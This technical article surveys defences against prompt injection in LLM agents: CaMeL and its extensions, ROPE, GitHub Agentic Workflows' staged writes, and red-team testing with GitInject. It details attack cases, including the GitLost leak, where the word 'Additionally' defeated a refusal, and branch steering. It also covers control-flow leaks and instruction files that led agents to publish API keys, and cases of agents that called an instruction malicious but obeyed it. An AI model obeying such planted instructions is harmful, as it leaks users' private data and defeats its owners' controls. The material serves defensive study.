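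Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

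Suppose the release manager writes, "Find the release date of version 5 on this vendor's page and email it to the team", and supplies both addresses. The plan might look like this, with simplified function names:

```python
page = fetch_page(vendor_page)

release_date = ask_reader(
    "When will version 5 come out?",
    page,
    answer_type=Date,
)

send_email(
    recipient=team_address,
    subject="Version 5 release date",
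    body="The vendor's date is " + str(release_date),
)
```

The privileged model writes all of this before anything fetches the page. The interpreter then runs the first line and stores the page. In the second step, it gives the page and the question to the quarantined model, here called the reader, which has no tools and must answer with a date.

As the program runs, CaMeL's interpreter attaches labels called capabilities to each value. These labels record the value's source and who may read it. If a value is made from others, its labels also record where those came from.

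| Value | Source | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `team_address` | The user's request | Yes | The user |
| `page` | The vendor's website | No | Anyone |
| `release_date` | `page`, through the reader | No | Anyone |
| The email's body | Fixed text and `release_date` | No | Anyone |

Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_email`. In this example, the recipient must be trusted and allowed to read the contents. The team's address came from the user and the date is public, so the interpreter sends it.

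If the page contains a planted instruction to forward the user's inbox, nothing happens, because the reader has no tools and the program has no step that opens the inbox. If the reader follows an instruction to return a message with a malicious link, the program rejects the answer because it isn't a date. An instruction to send the email elsewhere also fails, because the recipient came from the request.

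The policy would matter if the user had said the team's address was on the page. The reader would then extract the address, and an attacker could replace it, as with Bob's. But the interpreter would label the address as untrusted, and CaMeL would block the email or ask the user to approve it.

If the page says 1 March when the real date is 1 June, the team still receives 1 March. The vendor can publish the wrong date, and a visitor may be able to make the reading model return a wrong date by commenting that the date has changed. The labels show where the date came from but not whether it is true, and the policy has to allow untrusted text in the body because the user asked for it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, reaches the same result for fixed plans. An injection can't add a call, but it can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then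 uses.

The mistake is minor if a team reads the email and checks the vendor's page before acting, but serious if another program uses the date to schedule a deployment.

### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks, with 40 in an office workspace, 21 in the chat program Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. Each attack test pairs a task with an attacker's goal and plants instructions for that goal in data that a tool returns. Researchers then measure how often the agent finishes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's goal.

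*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes results for CaMeL with two models:

| Tasks | Completed with o4-mini | Completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 52.8% | 1 of 288 |
| Workspace | 81.4% | 53.8% | 0 of 1,148 |
| Slack | 68.6% | 48.6% | 0 of 210 |
| Travel | 74.3% | 1.4% | 0 of 280 |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers of attack tests, not of the 97 tasks, so they probably measure how often the agent finished its work while under attack. The averages, weighted by number of tests, are about 76% for o4-mini and 45% for Gemini. Gemini's travel result isn't due to the tasks being impossible, because Gemini completed 64% of them with TACIT, the defence that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* introduces.

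Other researchers' tests of CaMeL also show strong security, but often a much larger drop in task completion. In *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL reduced task completion without attacks from 77.2% to 52.6% for GPT-5.4-mini, and from 89.5% to 38.6% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. At most 1.8% of attacks succeeded with any of the five models tested. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 629 tests of an adapted version of CaMeL, but that version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

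The policies account for part of this drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as with the policies off.

Planning first blocks many attacks even without a policy. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 banking tests by what each attack required, and in 97 the attacker needed a tool or file that a sensible plan for the user's task would never include.

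However, a plan can remove this protection. One task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policies, the privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The attacker couldn't change this program, but could still choose which tools it called by writing instructions in the file.

AgentDojo also counted two attacks as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation, and Garby and colleagues explain both. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a document that the attacker had changed. This is the same problem as the false date, but it involves money. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review, and the benchmark wrongly scored the quotation as a successful attack.

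### Why tasks go unfinished

In CaMeL, the privileged model has to write a working program for data it hasn't seen. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that in failed runs, MiniMax-M2.7 usually wrote the steps that fetched information but stopped before finishing the user's task. An unfinished program also blocks the attack, so the attack success rate can be low partly because the agent didn't finish its tasks.

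The program also has to handle each tool's output correctly without a trial run, so developers need to describe the format of that output in advance. Running two models also costs more. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

Much of this overhead disappears when the job is the same every time. A maintainer who wants a vendor's release date every Monday can write the ten-line program once, test it on real pages, and keep only the model that reads them. The privileged model is useful when users make requests that nobody can program in advance. Most workflows on GitHub do one known job, so a handwritten program seems the better choice.

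Adding CaMeL to an existing agent means rebuilding the code that runs its tool calls, as *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's alternative, Argus, attaches to a running agent through the Linux kernel and stops operations that don't fit the user's request. It needs no changes to the agent and kept at least 96.8% of task utility, but it blocked only 74.1% of attacks on average across four models. Argus is useful as an extra layer around an agent that nobody can rebuild, but it is a poor substitute for removing the agent's access to something valuable.

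### When one agent instructs another

Developers often have one agent delegate work to others, and each agent then treats the message it receives as its user's request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that running CaMeL on every agent doesn't protect the whole group.

One experiment used three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The orchestrator was asked to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack, and the database contained a planted instruction. The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans, but the orchestrator's plan included the summary, with the planted instruction in it, in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated that instruction as part of its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside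 address.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if they depend on anything a tool returned. The data keeps its labels and is passed as named variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model can use but not read. In the example, the orchestrator would have to write "send the attached summary to Julie on Slack" and pass the summary as a variable.

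The researchers adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and ran 949 attack tests on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement matters because every attack that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent used the gap between agents, and an attacker who knew about the gap would aim for it.

They measured the loss in task completion on a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment. Running CaMeL on each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. With the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models seem to be better at writing plans in advance. But all these tests ran without policies, so they don't measure the downside of policies that Garby and colleagues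 found on the banking tasks.

### Policies that someone has to write

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that someone has to write and maintain the system's policies. Strict policies also cause frequent approval requests, and people who see too many start approving everything. Willison says he has trouble with security policies himself, even after two decades of working on application security.

Even a careful policy can be wrong for a particular task. *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a March 2026 position paper by Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, discusses CaMeL's policy for sending money. Roughly, the user must have named the recipient, and the recipient must be allowed to see the payment details. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks the payment because the account number comes from the bill and not from the user. If the user asks it to pay Joe back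 for some flowers, the agent may look up the price online. An attacker could plant a much higher price there, and the policy would allow the payment because it doesn't restrict where the amount comes from.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, try to fix this by choosing the rules separately for each request. Developers first list the parameters that could cause harm, such as a payment's recipient, and give each a default rule. When a request arrives, a model that sees only trusted information adjusts those rules. It can accept values from three kinds of source:

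- the user's request and the user's own account details;
- a source the user named, if the platform can authenticate it;
- protected records of the user's own actions, such as completed orders.

The agent then works freely and can change its plan as it reads. Before each call that changes something, ordinary code checks the listed parameters. Write f for the tool, p for one of its listed parameters, x for the value the agent proposes, and Adm(f, p) for the values that the rule currently accepts. The call goes ahead only if:

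x ∈ Adm(f, p), for every listed parameter p of f

If the user asks the agent to email the address in Alice's latest message, the rule can accept only addresses from messages sent from Alice's account. An address in a stranger's email signed "Alice" fails the check, however persuasive the email is.

ROPE's developers tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 49.6% to 0.3%. Task completion without attacks also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%, a loss of more than a fifth of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. With three other defences that restrict tools or data, the agent completed between 6.7% and 18.3% of tasks.

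ROPE also depends on the list of parameters and on which records are treated as trusted. In the release-date example, a rule can fix the recipient, but it has to allow text from the vendor's page in the body, so the false date gets through again. On GitHub, a rule could allow comments from a named maintainer, but only if nobody else can edit them. That condition can fail, as in RyotaK's attack on Claude Code Action, where a stolen token could be used to change a trusted person's issue.

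Rules based on origin can block useful work even when they stop every attack. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Defense*, tested such rules against instructions hidden in an email signature's logo. Their system attached a signed "untrusted" label to anything a tool decoded from an image. None of the attacks succeeded, but only 67% of legitimate tasks finished. That figure rose to 100% after they added an audited way to mark particular content as trusted, which requires someone to decide what to trust.

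### Plans that depend on what the agent finds

Xiang and colleagues object mainly that many jobs can't be fully planned in advance. An agent fetching sales figures may find that the company has replaced the address the agent was told to use. An agent fixing a failed test has to read the error before it knows which file to open, and each fix may reveal another error. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning, so the benchmark makes fixed plans look more practical than they are.

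One reply is to put branches in the plan, so that the program can try the new address if the first one fails. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which combines several proposed plans because a single plan may leave out a situation the agent will meet. Branches help with failures the planner can foresee, but nobody can list every error a debugging agent might find.

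An attacker can also influence which branch of a plan the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this branch steering. A website can display a fake button to make the agent take a dangerous path already in its plan. In the release-date example, suppose the plan cancels a deployment if the vendor announces a delay. Anyone who can make the reader report a delay can then cancel the deployment without adding a step to the plan.

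COBRA limits the damage by setting, before the agent looks at the screen, which sites and tools each branch may use. If only untrusted content can determine which branch is right, it asks the user before starting. A maintainer can limit the damage in a handwritten plan in a similar way, by making sure every branch would be acceptable if a stranger chose it.

Xiang and colleagues go further and argue that the agent should be able to change its plan and policy as it works, with another model judging some of the changes. They accept that an attacker can deceive the judge too, so they would show it only a short structured description of the proposed change, such as "replace the old sales address with the new one", and never the raw page. They also suggest having a model write a small checking program for each step. For the release date, the program could accept only the value in the page's "Release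 date" field. A planted sentence elsewhere on the page would then have no effect, although the vendor could still enter a false date.

These are proposals rather than tested systems, and they are explicit that using a model as judge gives up any complete guarantee. They aim to make attacks take a lot of effort, as attacks on a careful human assistant do. But a structured description can still contain a name or address that the attacker chose.

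The disagreement is partly about what people want to build. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give up on general-purpose agents and look for specific ones that can be safe now, while Xiang and colleagues explicitly exclude agents with predefined workflows. A maintainer automating one known job can follow Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Debugging is closer to the work Xiang and colleagues have in mind, and an agent that does it also needs a container and staged writes.

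### Leaks through the choice of action

An attacker can also learn something private from which action a program takes. Suppose the reader receives the vendor's page together with the team's secret roadmap, and has to output "yes" if the new date causes a conflict and "no" otherwise. If the output is "yes", the program sends the vendor a fixed message asking for a call. The vendor could plant an instruction on the page to answer "yes" only if the roadmap mentions a rival's product. The message would contain nothing secret, but the vendor would learn about the roadmap from whether it arrived.

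*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* confirms that labels which follow data but ignore branches can't stop leaks through branches for every plan. CaMeL does track branches, and it blocks an email to an outsider if the decision to send it depended on a private value. But Garby and colleagues found a way around the check. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as private only when the change happens. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL still treats the variable as public even though it reveals that the balance isn't low.

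They found a second leak in the code around the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL can try again, and whether the program was blocked may depend on private data. One attempt reveals very little, but repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because it doesn't retry. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the first leak.

Both leaks require a suitable program, and the attacker doesn't write the program. That makes them much harder to exploit than an ordinary injection, though a planner that handles thousands of requests may eventually write a suitable program by accident.

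Garby and colleagues address this with a small programming language in which every operation carries the labels along. A computer-checked proof shows that private values can't influence public ones except by making a program fail to finish. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. It completed more tasks partly because a plan can explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted. Both successful attacks relied on this, in a task where the user had told the agent to pay whatever was specified in a file.

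The maintainer of a handwritten plan can avoid the roadmap leak more simply by giving the reading model only the vendor's page and having it return the date. A script can then compare that date with the roadmap and send the result only to the team.

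## Limiting permissions, secrets and writes

An agent that debugs code needs more freedom than a fixed plan allows. Its developer therefore has to assume that a stranger will sometimes take control of it, and has to limit what the stranger could make it do.

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a detailed public example of this approach. A developer describes a job in Markdown with a block of settings, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. The system has been in public preview since 11 June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). In July, researchers showed that they could prompt an agent running in it to publish the contents of a private repository.

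### One run, from issue to comment

Suppose a workflow uses an agent to read each new issue, add a label and post one comment. GitHub designed the system assuming that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

In an ordinary workflow, all steps in a job share one machine, so a hijacked agent can look for credentials that other steps use. GitHub instead runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment on that machine, and keeps the credentials outside the container. A proxy holds the key for the model provider and passes the agent's requests to the model. A gateway holds the GitHub token and runs the tools that read from GitHub. A firewall lets the agent connect only to approved domains.

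The agent may still need the machine's compilers and scripts, so GitHub gives it read-only access to the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones.

The agent has no permission to write to GitHub. When it wants to post a comment, it calls a tool that records the request in a file. This is a staged write, a change that a model step proposes and separate code checks before applying. After the agent has finished, the workflow passes the file to another job, which has write permission. That job checks three things:

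- Type: the developer must have allowed this kind of write. An agent that may only comment can't open a pull request.
- Number: the developer sets a maximum for each kind.
- Content: code removes credentials and unwanted links from the text.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) also requires the job to post its comments on the issue that started the run, unless the developer explicitly lets the agent choose another. Google's example labeller lacked that rule, so one issue could change the labels on another. A job that creates issues should have permission to write issues but not pull requests.

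Most of the checks are ordinary code, but two depend on a model:

| Check | Scripted or model | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Scripted | The settings, expressions and third-party actions |
| Role check | Scripted | Who started the run |
| Integrity filter | Scripted | Who wrote the text the agent wants to read |
| Repository guard | Scripted | Which repositories the agent may read |
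| Firewall | Scripted | Where the agent connects |
| The agent's own refusal | Model | Whether an instruction seems hostile |
| Threat detection | Model, by default | Whether the proposed writes look like an attack |
| Write checks | Scripted | Type, number and content |

Threat detection runs between the agent and the job that writes. It normally uses the same AI engine as the agent, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, so wording that misleads the agent may well mislead threat detection too. A developer can choose a different engine, or turn the model off and run scripted scanners.

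According to that documentation, from April 2026, nothing will be written if threat detection fails to run. But in July one of GitHub's own workflows opened a pull request after its detector had produced no result. Threat detection was in "warn mode", which attaches a warning and leaves the checking to a person. Anyone relying on threat detection needs to know which mode is on.

Even when every part works, an agent can propose a comment that is plausible and permitted but wrong. The specification lists this as a remaining risk and suggests monitoring and periodic review.

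### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Sasi Levi of Noma Security published GitLost, an attack on such a workflow. His test workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and replied with a public comment, and it could also read other repositories in the same account, including a private one.

The test issue looked like a note from a sales executive after a customer meeting. It contained three questions, about the colour of a login page, the contents of the README file (a project's introductory page) in the public repository, and the contents of the README in the private one. The agent answered all three in a public comment. The private README contained only a title and a short description, but the agent could have copied any file it was able to read.

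Invariant Labs demonstrated much the same leak 14 months earlier, with an agent running on a user's own computer. GitLost is more troubling because its agent ran inside a system designed to contain hijacked agents.

The attack required read access to the private repository. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that an agentic workflow can't normally read other private repositories. Somebody therefore had to supply an extra token, which a reviewer could easily have overlooked. The settings block in Levi's published workflow lists only read access to the workflow's own repository and permission to comment. GitHub lets developers store the extra token as a secret with a special name, which the system uses even though the workflow file never mentions it.

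Each check in the test worked roughly as designed and missed the leak:

- The agent's GitHub token was read-only, but stealing a file requires only reading it.
- The firewall didn't matter, because the data left through a GitHub comment.
- The write checks found one comment, where the developer had allowed comments. The text contained no credential to remove.
- Threat detection reports on three things: prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes. A private README is neither a secret in that sense nor a code change, so the detector could have caught this only by recognising the injection.

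Levi found that putting the word "Additionally" before the last request made the model comply where it had otherwise refused. Reports disagree about which of the two model-based checks this defeated. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot's own refusal failed, although the published workflow names Claude Opus 4.6. Other coverage says the threat detection job failed. Levi described the model as reframing its output instead of refusing, which better fits the first account.

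The gap in the scripted part matters more because GitHub could close it. The gateway has one guard that limits what the agent reads and another that limits where it can write data. If a developer limits reading to named repositories, the compiler derives a matching limit for writing. But if the agent could read everything its token could reach, which was the default, the compiler set the write guard to accept everything, according to GitHub.

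### Misconfiguration or design flaw

Several developers objected on Levi's public test issue that he had created the broad token himself and given it to an agent. GitHub's documentation already advised giving agents access to as few repositories as possible. On this view, GitLost is like running a stranger's code in a job that holds secrets, and whoever set it up is at fault.

SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma described the vulnerability as critical and open to unauthenticated attackers. Not every agentic workflow was exposed, though, because a workflow with default permissions could not access other private repositories.

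The test is also weaker evidence about attacks by outsiders than the headlines suggest. By default, public repositories filter out text from people the project hasn't approved, and Levi's compiled workflow included a setting for that filter. Noma posted and assigned the issue itself, in its own repository. If the issue passed the filter because its author counted as trusted, a stranger's issue might have been blocked.

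Around January 2026, GitHub's documentation described an automatic lockdown mode that would stop workflows in public repositories from using a token's access to private ones. By May, the documented default let the agent read every repository its token could reach. Either the protection had changed or it didn't cover this case. A developer who had read the earlier page had good reason to believe that private repositories were protected.

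"Misconfiguration" describes why the agent could read the private file, and "design flaw" describes why it could then publish it. If only one label is allowed, "design flaw" seems fairer, because a team may have a good reason to let an agent read private code, and the platform can more easily notice that private text is about to go into a public comment. GitHub has accepted similar responsibility elsewhere by making its checkout action refuse the most common forms of the mistake that the objectors compared GitLost to.

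GitHub didn't answer questions from The Register, and by 8 July it hadn't added the documentation warning that Levi's company had proposed. Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, reports that GitHub later updated its documentation and that Noma considers the flaw still live. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, reports that as of September GitLost had no entry in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities and no known attack had used it.

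The code is more encouraging. On 12 July, GitHub merged a change that lets developers opt out of two protections against moving private data into public places. One restricts the agent to public repositories, and the other takes account of whether the destination is public. The need to opt out means the protections are meant to be on by default. Strict mode, a more restrictive way of compiling workflows, rejects the blanket opt-out. The change doesn't mention GitLost, and the protections were already in the gateway's specification, so GitHub may have planned them before the disclosure.

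Ordinary code can stop text from a private repository from reaching a public comment, whatever the model outputs. Some coverage said that GitLost couldn't be fixed in code, but that is true only of the injection itself.

### Who starts a run and whose text it reads

A developer can limit who can start an agent. In GitHub's system, the "roles" setting lists the levels of repository access that allow someone to trigger a run, according to Libre-Chip's *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, a copy of GitHub's instructions. This keeps strangers from starting the agent at will, including to run up the bill.

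Checking who can start an agent doesn't keep out text written by strangers. A maintainer who assigns an issue to the agent passes the check, but a stranger may have written the issue, as in Guan's attack on Copilot. Automation can also remove the protection. Normally a maintainer has to assign an issue, but Levi's scenario assumes a project that assigns new issues automatically, so anyone who opens one starts the agent. *GitInject* studied this kind of unapproved run.

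GitHub's integrity filter sorts content into four levels of trust (merged, approved, unapproved and none) and hides anything below the developer's chosen level from the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the filter relies on the text's source rather than its wording because attackers can keep rewording an instruction or split it across several fields.

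The filter works well for an agent that writes documentation from merged changes. A triage agent has to read reports from strangers, so its developer has to loosen the filter and rely on the other limits.

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

A token should reach only the repositories that the job needs. A labeller needs one. These settings would suit it:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
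tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: current    # this repository only
    min-integrity: none       # strangers' reports must get through
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, question, feature]
    max: 1
max-ai-credits: 100           # about $1 a run
```

The `allowed-repos` line makes the gateway refuse access to other repositories even if the token grants access to them, which would have stopped GitLost. A narrow token is still better, because it also limits the damage if the gateway has a bug or someone steals the token.

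If a job needs access to a second repository, GitHub prefers a GitHub App to a personal access token, partly because the system regularly and automatically replaces the app's tokens, according to GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations*. *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows* reports that, since June 2026, organisations have been able to run Copilot in these workflows without storing a personal token.

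Giving a token a short life helps only if someone steals it. Cline's attacker probably stole a publishing token nearly three weeks before using it, and the token would have been useless if it had expired by then. Nobody stole the token in GitLost. The agent used it during the run, so it would have leaked the same file even if the token had expired a minute later.

Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) advises treating any workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has secrets, a tool for reading files or a way to communicate externally. A file-reading tool can expose credentials stored in files on a badly isolated machine.

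### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta proposed a quick test for whether an agent has too much power, which it called the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

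If a job requires all three, a person should supervise the agent, or another reliable check should validate its actions. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions, but C also covers changes, so the rule applies to sabotage as well as theft.

Levi's workflow had all three. Its owner could have removed A by letting the agent read only approved text, B by taking away the extra token, or C by sending the answer somewhere only maintainers could read it. For a public triage agent, B is usually the easiest to remove, since sorting bug reports rarely requires private data.

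An agent with only A and C can still do damage, such as closing valid reports. The rule also covers only a single session, so it misses instructions that an agent carries over in its memory. GitHub's specification addresses this by keeping a separate memory store for each trust level, so a run that read strangers' text can't write notes for a more trusted one.

Staged writes can count as the "other reliable check", but only for the property being checked. In GitLost, the write checks reliably established that the agent was posting one comment, but not the more important fact of where the comment's contents came from.

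### Human approval

A person can approve a run before it starts, each tool call as the agent works, or the staged writes at the end. Reviewers have the most information at the end, because they see the exact text that will appear. A maintainer reviewing the GitLost reply would have had a good chance of stopping it, since the comment named the private repository.

The evidence on whether reviewers notice attacks is mostly indirect and not very encouraging. Guan hid his instructions from the maintainer, Invariant says many people stop checking tool calls, and attackers in Gray Swan's contest got every model to do harm and hide it from the user.

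GitHub describes an agent that Microsoft's Aspire team uses in its normal work. The agent reads the team's merged code changes, drafts documentation in a separate repository, and asks the engineer who made each change to review the draft. In 30 days the team merged 82 of these drafts, with a median time of 44.8 hours and a merge rate of 100%.

That rate could mean the drafts were good, engineers corrected them first, or engineers approved whatever arrived. Nobody was attacking the workflow, so the rate can't show whether a reviewer would have spotted a planted sentence. The engineers were reading about their own code, which made mistakes easier to notice. A maintainer checking an agent's reply to a stranger may know much less about the subject.

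Waiting nearly two days for review is fine for documentation that used to appear after the feature had shipped, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that gives reporters a first response. Reviewing 82 drafts a month at ten minutes each would also take almost 14 hours. GitHub's specification rejects manual approval as a general solution because it is a bottleneck.

Approval can be much faster when someone is waiting for the change. GitHub merged its change on private-to-public data the same day an agent wrote it. Copilot had reviewed the code automatically and left six comments, one of which led to a fix for text that could have entered a shell script unchecked. A model reviewer can therefore help catch accidental mistakes, but an attacker may be able to mislead both the reviewer and the agent.

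It seems best to require human approval only for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as publishing a release or merging code. The reviewer should see the raw text, including anything GitHub would hide, and a list of the repositories the agent read. The agent can apply labels without approval, because a maintainer can change them later.

### Bills, spam and the harm that remains

Each run uses a paid model, so a stranger who triggers runs can cost a project money without stealing anything. By default, GitHub stops a run at 1,000 credits (about $10) and a workflow at 5,000 credits a day (about $50). GitHub warns that the counts are estimates and may not match the provider's invoice.

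In GitHub's example of a triage workflow, six runs cost $2.57, or about 43 cents each. The default limit for one run is 23 times that, so a developer can safely lower it. At 43 cents a run, an attacker could use up the daily limit by filing about 117 junk issues, and the workflow would then skip genuine reports too.

The table assumes that the attacker has already persuaded the model, except where a limit keeps the text from reaching it.

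| Limit | Harm it prevents | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting who can start a run | Strangers starting the agent at will and running up bills | Instructions in text that a trusted person gives the agent |
| Filtering text by author | Injections from people the project hasn't approved | Attacks through trusted accounts, and honest reports the agent never sees |
| Read-only agent | Direct changes to code and issues | Leaks of anything it can read, through a permitted write |
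| Token for one repository | Leaks from other private repositories | Leaks from that repository, if it is private |
| Short-lived token | Use of a stolen token weeks later | Misuse during the run |
| Credentials in outside proxies | Theft of the model key or GitHub token | Use of the model and tools at the project's expense |
| Container and firewall | Tampering with other steps, and uploads to an attacker's server | Leaks through GitHub itself |
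| Limits on type and number of writes | Mass spam and actions the developer never allowed | A few spam comments per run, and wrong labels |
| Scripted content checks | Recognisable credentials and unwanted links | Private prose, false statements and bad advice |
| Block on private-to-public data | Leaks like GitLost | Wrong judgements based on public text |
| Model-based threat detection | Some attacks that fixed rules can't recognise | Attacks that persuade the detector too |
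| Human approval | Bad actions that a reviewer can see and understand | Hidden or subtle harm, and delays of hours or days |
| Spending caps | Unlimited model bills | Bills up to the cap, and honest issues skipped once it is reached |

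## Testing the automation before and after release

A workflow's settings specify which limits should apply to an agent. To check whether they do, a developer has to run the workflow and attack it, preferably before strangers can reach it.

### Deciding what must not happen

"The agent resists injection" is too vague to test, because people can argue afterwards about whether it did. A list of forbidden outcomes settles this in advance. For the labeller with 12 permitted labels, the list could look like this:

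| Forbidden outcome | How to check |
|---|---|
| The issue gets a label that isn't on the list | Read the issue's labels through GitHub's API |
| Anything else in the repository changes | Compare issues, branches and files before and after |
| A credential leaves the job | Plant a fake one, then search comments, logs and a test server for it |
| A run costs more than $1 | Read the model provider's usage record |

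A wrong label from the permitted list is missing from the table because the developer has already accepted that risk.

All four checks rely on what happened rather than on the agent's account of it. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of coding agents working in poisoned repositories, uses the same kind of test. The researchers plant a secret and count an attack as successful only if their mock server receives it. They separately record whether the agent gave a warning. Testers need both results because a model can call an instruction malicious and still follow it, as happened in six of Khodayari and colleagues' runs.

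If the agent writes code, the project's ordinary tests aren't enough to show that the code is secure. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) checks agents' code for security as well as function, because a patch can pass every functional test and still be vulnerable.

The test also needs harmless tasks, or a workflow that refuses everything will get a perfect score. At least one should be an honest bug report that quotes a prompt injection, since real projects receive those.

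### Running the real workflow in a disposable repository

Jafar Isbarov and colleagues (2026) built *GitInject*, an open-source program that attacks real GitHub workflows in repositories it creates for the purpose. A run goes through six steps:

1. Create a new repository containing the workflow, some source files and the secrets it needs.
2. Put the hostile text into an issue, a pull request or a file.
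3. Trigger the event, so that GitHub starts the workflow as usual.
4. Wait for it to finish and download the logs.
5. Check the outcome.
6. Delete the repository.

This typically takes one to two minutes. Ordinary code checks the outcome wherever possible, because injected instructions can't influence it. The exception is a code review that leaves out a flaw. No simple rule can detect that omission, so a model judged those cases, and the researchers then read every verdict themselves.

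Tests should use separate accounts for the attacker and the maintainer. In one of the researchers' attacks, a failing test printed instructions into its error log, and a repair workflow passed the log to Claude. When they ran the attack from the repository owner's account, Claude moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because it checks a field that GitHub leaves empty for forks. A tester who used only the owner's account would have reported a serious flaw without learning that outsiders can't exploit it. Levi's GitLost test also leaves it unclear whether an outsider could carry out the attack, since his company posted the issue in its own repository.

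The test repository should also look ordinary, because a model may act more cautiously in a folder called "red-team-3" than in a real project. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) advises committing planted files before the agent starts, because Git otherwise lists them as recent changes. It also advises reporting results both with and without any names or files that hint at a security test.

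Most of the secrets used in testing can be fake, but the model's API key has to work. A separate key with a low spending limit reduces the money lost if an attack succeeds.

Attackers appear to test their attacks in much the same way. Microsoft found someone submitting malicious issues to a very permissive workflow in a fork of a large documentation project, and believes the sender was checking which ones worked.

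### Instruction files from a contributor's branch

Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attacks on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each attack five times on each model they tested it against. Of 23 pairings of an attack with a workflow, 15 succeeded on at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity.

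The worst results came from the instruction files that coding agents load at startup, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. A workflow that reviews a pull request often fetches the contributor's version of the project. The agent then loads the contributor's version of these files and gives a stranger's text the same authority as instructions from the maintainers.

The researchers isolated this effect by testing the same instruction in the pull request's description and in GEMINI.md. The instruction was for Google's agent to recover its own API key from another process on the machine and publish it. They tested three Gemini models, with five runs per model in each place. The instruction succeeded in every run when it was in GEMINI.md and in none when it was in the description.

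The researchers had to make one change to Google's workflow for the test. They switched its trigger to pull_request_target, because GitHub would otherwise have withheld the key from a fork's pull request. Google documents that option with a security warning, so only projects that chose it are exposed to this particular theft.

The table counts attacks rather than runs, and leaves out one that only runs up the model bill.

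| Model | Succeeded from pull request or issue text | Succeeded from an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
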